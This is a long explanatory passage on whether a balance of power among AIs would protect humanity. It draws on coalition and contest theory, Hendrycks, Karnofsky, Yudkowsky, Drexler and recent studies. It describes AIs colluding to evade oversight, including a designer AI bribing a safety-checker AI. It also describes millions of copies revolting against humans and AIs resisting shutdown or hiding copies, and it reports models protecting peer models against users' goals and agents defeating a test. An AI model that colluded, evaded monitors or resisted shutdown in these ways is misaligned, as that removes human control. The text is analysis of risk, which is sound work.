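A balance that holds on Earth could still fail in space. Millidge expects defenders to have the advantage over interstellar distances, so whoever settles a region first will probably keep it. An AI that controlled most of the sun's energy might stop its rivals from launching probes without destroying those rivals. But he estimates that it would have to keep stopping them for thousands and perhaps millions of years, and they could combine against it in that time.

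### Which actors a coalition needs

The idea that rivals combine against the strongest is much older than AI. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) sets out exact conditions for it to work. In its model, states compete for resources, and a coalition with more than half of the total can take everything the others have. Leaders want more resources, but they also want their countries to survive. Before they join an alliance or a war, they consider what situation it would leave them in.

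The theory distinguishes two kinds of stability. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, who extended it in a 1989 book, call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. The stricter kind, resource stability, requires that states' shares of resources change only because some economies grow faster than others.

A *minimal winning coalition* has more than half of the resources and would lose its majority if any member left. An actor that belongs to at least one such coalition is safe from elimination because the coalition needs it for a majority, but an actor that belongs to none can lose everything. Here are four ways to divide 100 units.

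| Shares | Minimal winning coalitions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | Any two actors | All three survive |
| 60, 25, 15 | The strongest alone | The strongest can take everything |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40 + 30; 40 + 20; 30 + 20 + 10 | All four survive |
| 40, 32, 20, 8 | 40 + 32; 40 + 20; 32 + 20 | The weakest can lose everything |

In the first case, the two strongest actors could attack the weakest, since together they have 75 of the 100 units. The weakest can escape by giving 10 of its 25 units to the strongest, which leaves 50, 35 and 15. This division is stable. The strongest has exactly half, which isn't enough to win alone, and the other two together also have only half. Neither of them will help the strongest take more, because it could then turn on its helper.

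So the balance prevents a takeover but doesn't protect anyone's property, and in this case the strongest actor gained from it. That qualifies Millidge's argument, since rivals in the model only have to keep the strongest actor from gaining a majority. Within that limit, they may find it more profitable to join it against someone weaker than to ally against it.

In the fourth case, the weakest AI can't protect itself by giving units to the strongest, because even all 8 of its units would bring the strongest to only 48. The others have no reason to defend it either, since whoever takes those 8 units will still have less than half. It disappears, and the three survivors remain in balance.

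### The weakest party's position

If the weakest party is humanity and the others are AIs, the last two cases differ only in that 2 units have moved from humanity to the second-strongest AI. Humanity is safe with 10 units and in danger with 8, although no AI dominates in either case.

Growth can remove that safety quickly. In the third case, the AIs with 30 and 20 units together have exactly half the total, so they need humanity's 10 for a majority. If all three AIs grow by 1% and humanity doesn't, those two have 50.5 units out of 100.9. That is just over half, so no coalition needs humanity any more.

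Humanity's influence also depends on the number of AIs. With 9 units, humanity can give either of two AIs with 46 and 45 units a majority. It can't do this among three AIs with 31, 30 and 30, because any two of them already have a majority. With four AIs at 23 each and humanity at 8, humanity can again decide the outcome, because two AIs together have 46 units and its 8 would give them a majority.

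These exact thresholds are unrealistic, because the outcome of a real fight doesn't change at precisely 50%. The more believable general lesson is that a weak party has influence when the strong are closely divided and it can tip the result. The weak party also has to be a welcome ally, and the AIs may prefer to ally with one another.

The outcome also depends on who counts as one actor. If computing power were the only resource and the United States acted as one, its 72% share of the AI computing power added since 2022 would put it in the position of the actor with 60 in the second case, and no coalition could stop it. But several competing companies own that computing power, and their AI systems may have different goals from each other and from the government.

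Ordeshook and colleagues also add economic growth, the costs of war, geography and preventive war to the theory. Growth can give actors a reason to fight even when they are in balance, because an actor that expects a rival to hold more than half of all resources next year is better off attacking this year. In the example of the leader and its four rivals, any two of the rivals would have this reason to attack during the first three months.

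The members of a winning coalition must then avoid being defeated by one another. If the actors with 35 and 25 units defeat the one with 40, both are safe only if they end up with 50 each, so the weaker ally must receive 25 of the captured units and the stronger only 15. The stronger ally has a strong incentive to break that agreement during the war, and the weaker one may refuse to fight because it fears this. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) examines when states remain sovereign in this harder case, where no outsider can enforce an agreement.

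Adding actors doesn't steadily increase stability. R. Harrison Wagner modelled the balance of power as a game in 1986 and found that systems of two to five actors can be stable, though three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. Conflicts of interest between the actors made his systems more stable, and each type of system he examined had at least one distribution of power that led to peace. In the lag-attack-defence model, by contrast, extra rivals can only make sole control harder to win, because they never make deals with the leader.

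### When a small advantage decides a fight

A majority always wins in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Hirshleifer (1995) lets the odds of winning vary in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include rival states, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contestant divides its effort between using what it has and fighting to keep it or get more.

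Economists call a formula that turns fighting effort into odds a *contest success function*. The one in Hirshleifer's model raises the ratio of the two efforts to a power, m:

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, or the shares of the resources each ends up with. The exponent m measures decisiveness. When m is low, extra effort brings quickly diminishing returns, as on the Western Front for most of the First World War, where much larger attacks gained little ground. When m is high, a side that puts in modestly more effort wins nearly everything.

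Suppose one side has twice the resources of the other, and both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. After each round, they hold resources in proportion to the shares they won. The ratio of their resources is therefore raised to the power m in every round.

| Value of m | Stronger side's share after one round | Ratio after one round | Ratio after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
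| 0.5 | 59% | 1.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 94% | 16 to 1 | 65,536 to 1 |

When m is 0.5, fighting evens out the imbalance. At 1 it preserves the imbalance, and at 4 the weaker side is defeated almost at once. The turning point in this example is m = 1, for much the same reason that p = 1 is the turning point in the growth law, although m describes fighting and p describes growth. An AI world could have a low m and a high p, in which case fights would narrow the gaps that growth keeps opening.

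According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can last only if fighting is not too decisive and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to remain viable. Income can fall below that minimum even when nobody loses a battle, because fighting uses it up.

Gordon Tullock's contest model, a standard tool in economics, shows how a contest between equals can leave all of them with too little to survive. When N equal contestants compete for a prize worth V, each spends mV(N − 1)/N² in equilibrium, where m measures how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. If the prize is 100 and m is 0.5, two contestants spend 12.5 each and keep 37.5 on average. If m is 1, they spend 25 each and keep 25. Ten contestants with m at 1 spend 9 each and keep only 1. If each needed 5 to survive, the system would break down even though all ten were equal. People need food, land and clean air, so a contest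 that the AIs around them survive could still leave people with less than they need.

According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can break down in two ways. It can turn into an organised system such as a hierarchy, with a singleton as the extreme case. It can also turn into what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds or defends anything and everyone consumes what they can on the move, like fish in the open sea. People who worry about one AI taking over have hierarchy in mind. Under amorphy no AI would be in charge, but humans would be unsafe because they can't relocate as easily as software can.

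Decisiveness also determines how much an alliance helps. For example, a leader might have 40 units and two rivals 30 each, with all three putting everything into the fight.

| Value of m | One rival's chance against the leader | Both rivals' chance together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 55% |
| 1 | 43% | 60% |
| 4 | 24% | 84% |

The rivals hardly need each other when m is low, but when it is high, a rival that fights alone will probably lose and an alliance will probably win. A coalition therefore achieves the most under the same conditions that make a front-runner most dangerous, provided that it forms in time and its members can trust each other afterwards.

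Nobody knows the value of m for a conflict between AIs. Hacking could be very decisive if the AIs run the same software. A war that depends on factories, fuel and territory would probably be less decisive. The value of m might also change during a single conflict, if an AI took control of its rivals' computers and then had to hold their power stations.

### How often states have balanced

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether war is less likely when power is even or when one state is far ahead (Powell 1996, *Stability and the Distribution of Power*). In statistical studies, Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found an even distribution more stable, while Woosang Kim and William Moul, in separate work, found the opposite. Powell's model suggests that war is least likely when the existing division of benefits matches what each side could expect to win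 by force, however power is divided. In later work on three states, he found no general tendency to balance against the stronger side.

A balance of power doesn't require peace, though. The wars that European coalitions fought against Louis XIV and Napoleon were terrible, but they prevented one state from ruling the continent. These coalitions are the best evidence for Millidge's argument. He thinks that by the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, coalition politics had become the main obstacle to a single empire.

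Even these coalitions were slow and unreliable. In 1812 Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia. Like much of Europe, they turned on him only after he had lost most of his army there, and they joined the coalition that defeated him a year later. Rivals of a superintelligent front-runner couldn't count on it making a mistake as disastrous as that invasion.

Outside Europe, conquerors often won. Between 230 and 221 BCE the state of Qin conquered the six other major Chinese states one after another. Some of them had earlier formed alliances against Qin, but these fell apart, and Qi, the last to fall, stood aside while Qin defeated the rest. By one count, a single dominant state ruled China for about 72% of the next 2,234 years, and Egypt for 87% of the time between 2686 and 1069 BCE.

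These figures exaggerate how easily balances fail, because the Chinese count begins in the year that Qin won. Mountains, desert and sea also kept China fairly isolated, so the losers had few outsiders to call on, though AIs on one planet would have none.

The political scientist William Wohlforth went further in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that once the leading state is far enough ahead, other states stop trying to balance against it, because opposing it would demand too much and have too little chance of success. His example was the United States, which faced no opposing alliance of great powers after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. He added that geography discouraged opposition, because the potential challengers were neighbours in Europe and Asia, and any that armed itself against distant America would first alarm the states next door.

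The United States had far less than half of the world's output, so his threshold must be lower than the one in Niou and Ordeshook's model. A simple adjustment explains how. Suppose allies can use only a fraction d of their combined strength, because they quarrel, duplicate each other's work or leave the fighting to someone else. A leader with share s of all resources then outweighs everyone else when

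s > d/(1 + d)

If the allies cooperate perfectly, the leader needs more than 50% of total strength to outmatch them. It needs about 41% if they can use 70% of their combined strength, and about 33% if they can use half. If they can use 60% (d = 0.6), the balanced case of 40, 35 and 25 is no longer balanced, because the two weaker actors can use only 36 of their combined 60 against the leader's 40.

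The American case doesn't prove that a threshold exists. Many states may have left the United States unopposed because they didn't feel threatened, and nuclear weapons protected several of the others. China has since become a serious challenger mainly through its own growth, without leading a grand alliance. A misaligned AI would give its rivals a stronger motive to unite than the United States gave other states, but that wouldn't help if they were already too weak to stop it together.

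AIs might do better than states on d, since they could exchange plans in seconds and perhaps inspect one another's code. Geography has no exact counterpart among AIs, but states' fear of their neighbours does, because an AI that builds weapons to use against the strongest AI can also use them against its equals. The weaker AIs may therefore spend their effort watching each other.

### An alliance set up in advance

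A coalition that has to form during a crisis may form too late. Hendrycks proposes preparing one beforehand and calls it an AI Leviathan, after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. AIs with different goals, together with people, would give up some power to a common body in return for protection, and that body would act against any AI that tried to dominate.

Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In other animal groups the strongest male commonly rules, and Boehm studied how humans escaped this. He concluded that they formed a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which the weaker members of a group band together to hold down anyone who tries to rule them. Weapons helped too, because a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one. Hendrycks worries that AIs may have no equivalent of the pistol if they turn out to be very hard to destroy.

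He wants developers to build the means of cooperation early. Academics designed the internet without much thought for security, and decades of repairs haven't fully made up for it. In the earlier example, an alliance that was ready on the first day would have about nine months to act, while one that took eight months to negotiate would need every rival to join.

Hendrycks acknowledges that the alliance's main weakness is that it "would be useless" if one agent were stronger than all the rest combined. He doubts that power will be spread evenly, because wealth and resources often follow distributions in which a few at the top have most of the total. For example, he notes that eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of humanity.

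Whether an alliance can outweigh the strongest AI depends heavily on how steeply strength falls from one AI to the next. If the second-strongest AI has half the strength of the first, the third a third and so on, the leader has 48% of the total when there are four AIs and 34% when there are ten. With four or more AIs, an alliance of everyone else is stronger than the leader, and its advantage grows as more AIs appear. But if strength falls with the square of the rank, so that the second has a quarter and the third a ninth, the leader outweighs all the others combined, even if there are a million of them. In that case, encouraging thousands of small AI projects would not change the balance, but closing the gap between the first few AIs would.

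The alliance could also turn on the people it was meant to protect, so Hendrycks insists that it mustn't become fully independent of humans. He thinks a group of AIs with differing goals would plausibly be less dangerous than one powerful AI, but he doesn't see what humans could offer advanced AIs in the long run. His model for an unequal partnership is the reef coral, which gives algae shelter and the compounds they need, and receives up to 90% of the organic material they make.

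Humans would have to create that kind of dependence deliberately, for instance by designing AIs that can't function properly or reproduce unless people are doing well. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, this would make humanity a member of every winning coalition, however small its share of the resources. But Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs that get around the requirement, since an AI that doesn't need people can work more efficiently. He therefore sees such designs as a short-term measure, useful until people better understand how to live with advanced AIs.

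## AIs that combine against humans

Hendrycks's alliance would unite AIs against any one of them that tried to dominate. AIs could also unite against people, and then having many companies and governments own them might not help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He accepted that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. But if the AIs "collectively have different goals from humans" and are willing to work together, he wrote, what matters is the number and resources of all AIs compared with those of all humans.

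In one of the earlier coalition examples, humanity was safe with 10 units among AIs with 40, 30 and 20, because the two smaller AIs needed humanity's units for a majority. If the three AIs act together, they have 90 units and don't need humanity's.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains it can afford to run a great many copies. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations a second, figures he based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and chose to fit an AI arriving around 2036:

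10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

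Computers on that scale don't exist yet. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. A leading chip of 2022, with its share of the surrounding equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts and performs about 10^15 operations a second. With chips like that, the site could run about 7 million of Karnofsky's copies at once, but his training run would take 47 years. The computing used in a three-month training run there could run about 1.7 million copies for a year. Newer chips do more with each watt, so the site's true capacity may be a few times higher.

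On these assumptions, today's largest site would need about 180 times its computing power to match his illustration. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects that pace to slow. The largest sites would close the gap in under six years if they grew 2.5-fold a year, and in about three and a half if they grew 4.6-fold, so before 2036 in either case. The least certain number in this calculation is the 10^14, because nobody knows how much computing power a copy with human abilities would need.

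A large number of AIs would not necessarily be powerful, since people can unplug computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would be an obstacle for the AIs, which would first need somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps with the help of human allies. He compares them to a population on the edge of civil war, which mostly avoids hopeless local uprisings until it sees a chance to win together. Scattered incidents might give some warning, but peace could turn to revolt quickly.

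Keeping AIs scarce wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky uses researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere" to describe a world with plenty of computers but few AIs running on them. In such a world, a single escaped AI could make many copies of itself and meet little competition.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that humans consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. He left the reasons this might happen for later essays.

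### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In point 34 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the natural and obvious equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In point 35 he goes further, saying that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people try to play its members off against each other.

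His example is an AI that designs very small machines and another that checks the designs for danger. Unknown to their owners, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gains more by approving dangerous designs than by reporting them.

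Two AIs with different goals could still make such a deal. Suppose they are equally strong and a war between them would destroy 20% of everything they could win. Each then expects 40% from fighting and 50% from an even split. If people might switch both of them off, each also has a reason to help the other prevent that. Both would lose from a war or a shutdown, so their contest is not zero-sum even if each wants the whole universe. Some critics argue that it is, and that any alliance between them will therefore be temporary. The alliance may well be temporary, but it could still last long enough to defeat humanity.

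Greed is a poor explanation for why AIs would leave humans out. Twenty AIs sharing equally would get 5% each, and admitting humanity as an equal twenty-first partner would cut that to about 4.8%. Yudkowsky's reason is that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't tell a real commitment from a false one. Laws and contracts might bind humans and AIs without humans needing to understand the code.

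### Reading each other's code

AIs that can't trust one another face the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. For two AIs that check each other's work, cooperating would mean hiding each other's misbehaviour and defecting would mean reporting it.

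The result changes if the players are programs that can read each other before they choose. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If one player replaces it with a program that defects, the other player's program detects the difference and defects too, so the player gains nothing by switching. But the program also defects if the other player's program differs from it by a single character.

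A sturdier program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find that proof if the maximum length is large enough.

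Real AIs would know one another only partly, so Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs incomplete information about their opponents. Their measure of transparency runs from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly. Each program cooperates only if it is confident enough that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with.

When the programs needed 80% confidence, both sides defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every population reached it in simulations where higher-scoring programs became more common. For programs that needed only 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information. Programs that needed certainty required full transparency.

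The threshold is this sharp partly because the set of programs is small and partly because of an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The result still weakens the argument that AIs will gradually get better at coordinating, giving people time to notice. AIs might learn about one another gradually for years and still begin to cooperate quite suddenly.

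Those programs are also very short, while a language model is made up of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. Jonathan Paulson, in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), compares AIs that read each other's code to people who try to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

Language models can already read ordinary programs well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. When models wrote programs to play against each other, models told to deceive didn't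 do much better than their opponents.

Two AIs could negotiate by exchanging readable programs. But each would also have to convince the other that the program it handed over controlled its behaviour, and the other couldn't verify this by reading the program.

### Merging

Companies that want to work together can trade or merge. The cryptographer Wei Dai applied the same choice to AIs in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008). Companies that trade must pay to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of those costs, but the owners must then make sure that a larger organisation serves their interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because two AIs could create a third to pursue the goals of both.

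In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai describes this as combining utility functions, which give every possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two AIs' utility functions, and the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how strong each AI is.

Merging two AIs' goals into a weighted sum can leave one of them with nothing. Suppose the paperclip AI holds 60% of the combined power and the staple AI 40%, and each values every extra item equally. A merged AI that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples will make only paperclips, because each unit of resources scores more that way. The staple AI would refuse to merge on those terms. The two could instead agree on a lottery that the staple AI has a 40% chance of winning, or write a 60:40 division of resources into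 the merged AI's goal.

Hanson had suggested that humans could live like pensioners in a foreign country, protected by whatever laws the AIs used to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replies that AIs won't need such laws if they keep the peace by merging. Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it would seem unable to merge with an AI that doesn't, so safer AIs would lose one of the advantages of cooperation.

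Paulson objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine. Dai replies that they could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The two AIs might build it where both can watch, and give it their resources a little at a time, so that cheating at any step would gain little. But software can leave hidden copies of itself elsewhere, so it would be hard to check whether an AI had kept a promise to shut down afterwards.

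The successor's builders would also need a way to give it exactly the goals they intend. Humans don't have one, but *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), by the blogger Thane Ruthenis, assumes that superintelligences would find one. If humans had one too, Ruthenis points out, they wouldn't need to play AIs off against each other, because they could build an AI that shared their values.

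### Cooperating without contact

Ruthenis also describes an argument that AIs could conspire without communicating. Poor reasoners go wrong in many different ways, but reasoners become more alike as they improve. A superintelligence could then predict what another would do by looking at its own reasoning, much as you could predict an exact copy of yourself. If it decides to join a conspiracy, it can infer that the others will too. Humans would be left out because they reason differently and the AIs couldn't predict them as well.

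With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, cooperating can be the better choice even if the AIs aren't identical. If an AI expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r − (1 − r) and defecting is worth 3(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above two thirds.

That calculation treats an AI's own choice as evidence about someone else's, even though neither choice causes the other. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is sound, and their disagreement is a problem because the argument assumes that good reasoners will all reach the same answer.

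### Rival colonisers

Ruthenis thinks these mechanisms are plausible but unnecessary. Powerful groups that hate each other often combine against weaker ones because they talk more often and understand each other better. He imagines a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who offers to help one colonising nation trap another. The two nations meet constantly, so the threatened one soon learns of the scheme. It makes a better offer than the tribe can, and the two nations divide the territory.

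States have done something similar. In 1900 eight powers, including Russia and Japan, sent troops to China to defeat the Boxer uprising. Four years later, Russia and Japan went to war with each other, partly over territory in China.

One reader replied to Ruthenis that European colonisers mostly fought each other and that native peoples took sides. Outcomes varied greatly, and the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ethiopia is a stronger example for the reader's argument, because it defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 partly with rifles from France and Russia. But such success was rare, and by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent in Africa.

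AIs could push humans aside without any agreement among themselves. A comment on Paulson's post points out that the conquistadors fought one another while they were conquering.

### Making collusion difficult

The engineer K. Eric Drexler disputes that powerful AIs will collude by default. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he set out conditions that help or hinder collusion.

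| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few AIs need to take part | Many AIs need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any two AIs can communicate freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
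| They all know about these conditions | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the right-hand column are also good engineering. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a system in which several AIs compete to propose plans, others look for flaws, humans choose a plan, and specialised AIs carry out separate steps. The system can give trustworthy answers even if each AI is untrustworthy.

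Suppose one report is enough to stop a dangerous plan, and each AI that reviews it has a 5% chance of reporting it. If the reviewers decide independently, the plan gets past 20 of them 36% of the time and past 100 of them 0.6% of the time. If they are copies that always respond the same way, it gets past any number of them 95% of the time. So Drexler's scheme depends heavily on how different the reviewers are.

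Yudkowsky told Drexler in an online exchange that it is hubris to expect to make 20 entities much smarter than oneself defect against each other when they would all gain by cooperating. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and Yudkowsky offered none. Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what those AIs could do to protect the world before someone built stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use them to design and build defences in advance. Whether this is enough depends on how long the defences take to build, as with Buterin's d/acc.

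The bigger weakness is that people have to choose Drexler's arrangement and keep to it. Developers have commercial reasons to give their agents long memories and let them message each other freely, but doing so moves their systems towards the left-hand column.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection to Karnofsky. He argued that most arguments for collusion rely on AIs inspecting each other's code or merging their goals. Companies have little reason to let a competitor's AIs inspect their own, though they have good reason to make their AIs transparent to their own monitors. Many methods that could help AIs trust each other would also help humans check them. If AIs plot by email, a human can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan.

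Karnofsky replied that this assumes powerful techniques for keeping an AI to its owner's wishes, which not everyone expects to exist. Another reader argued that an AI much smarter than the monitoring tools could evade them. This is a serious problem if monitoring doesn't improve, but companies can use better AI to build better monitors. Kulveit himself didn't conclude that the world would be safe, since he expected an economy of AIs, companies and states that nobody knows how to keep in line with human interests.

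### How language models treat copies and strangers

Experiments show that a current model can behave very differently when it thinks it is playing against itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. A model gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish model keeps everything. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points.

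GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each combination of instructions. The researchers told the models that they faced either "another AI agent" or, falsely, themselves. The table shows how the average contribution changed when a model was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Both told to put the common good first | Both told to put their own score first |
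|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Models cooperated more with a supposed copy when given selfish instructions and less when given cooperative ones. The effect was fragile. When the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons, no change was larger than 1.3 points. Under selfish instructions, Llama 4 and Qwen3 instead gave less to a supposed copy.

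Telling a model how similar its opponent is can also lead it to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that models differ drastically in how they respond to this information, though some recent ones are consistent across games. The choice of questions used to measure similarity made little difference. Models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it highly similar to their own. An AI that overestimates similarity would trust unfamiliar AIs too readily, which would make an alliance easier to start and to betray.

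*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that labels can also reduce cooperation. Models in mixed groups cooperated less when they could see which model family each member belonged to. If stronger models behave the same way, an alliance of all AIs would be harder to form, but an alliance among copies of one model might not be.

A group of copies can also look as if it is cooperating when each copy is only following a fixed rule. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests five models in a game, originally designed to study climate policy, in which six players decide how much to contribute to protect the group from a shared risk. Several models could say which choice was better, and changed their answer correctly as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. To distinguish this from real cooperation, the researchers also seated models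 beside scripted partners and beside other models. An AI with a fixed habit of contributing has no loyalty to its copies, and a group of such AIs wouldn't necessarily keep cooperating when one of them could gain by leaving.

Models have also cooperated outside such games. According to *PROVE* (2026), agents that were meant to be isolated from one another worked together to defeat an OpenAI test in July 2026. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested, from American and Chinese developers, sometimes acted against its users' goals to protect another model. This is far from plotting against humanity, but nobody had given the models the goal of protecting each other.

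### One AI in ten

Some AIs might side with humanity. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. All copies of one model count as a single draw, so the chance that at least one AI sides with humanity depends on the number of independent draws.

| Independent draws | Chance that no AI shares human values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
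| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

If three companies' models did nearly all the world's work, people would probably have no advocates, however many copies were running. Even the figure for three draws may be too optimistic, because different companies' models often fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

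Statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent opinions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A thousand forecasters are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones if the correlation is 0.77, and to about 5 if it is 0.2.

Other tests show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, about double the researchers' baselines or more. More accurate models made the same mistakes more often, so the problem may get worse as AI improves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

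How much AIs differ in their factual errors is only a rough guide to how much they differ in their goals. Companies train their models on much of the same text but shape their behaviour with different methods, so the models' goals might differ more than their errors do. The goals might differ less if every method rewards good behaviour and fails to detect the same hidden motives.

Even if a tenth of AIs did side with people, their influence would depend on how the rest behaved. If the other nine tenths united and the two sides fought, Hirshleifer's formula would give the AIs siding with people 10% of the resources when m is 1 and about 0.015% when m is 4. If the others instead split into 30 groups with different goals and 3% of the strength each, the AIs siding with people would be more than three times as strong as any other group. A reader of Ruthenis's post argued similarly that AIs with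 some sympathy for humanity would have a natural point to rally around, as the democracies did in the Second World War. Rallying works best if the AIs' flaws vary widely. If the misaligned AIs come in large families of copies, each family could be as big as the group that sides with humans.

Advocates could do more by exposing a plot than by fighting, since in Drexler's arrangement one honest reviewer can stop a dangerous plan. But people would have to recognise which reviewer was honest. In the test on Colombian law, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The researchers already knew the right answers, but people who received conflicting warnings from machines smarter than themselves would not.

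## A bargain between humans and AIs

A united group of AIs might still prefer not to fight humanity. War destroys things that both sides want, so both could gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states so often fail to reach such agreements, and political scientists still use his bargaining model to study the causes of war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AIs.

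### What each side would accept

Suppose AIs, acting as one party, disagree with humanity over how to divide one unit of resources. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the AIs win with probability p. War causes losses of c_A for the AIs and c_H for humans, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, the AIs would get p − c_A from a war, and humans would get 1 − p − c_H.

The AIs therefore prefer peace if their share, x, is larger than p − c_A. Humans, who keep 1 − x, prefer peace if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_H, which is the same as x being smaller than p + c_H. Both sides prefer a deal to a war whenever

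p − c_A < x < p + c_H

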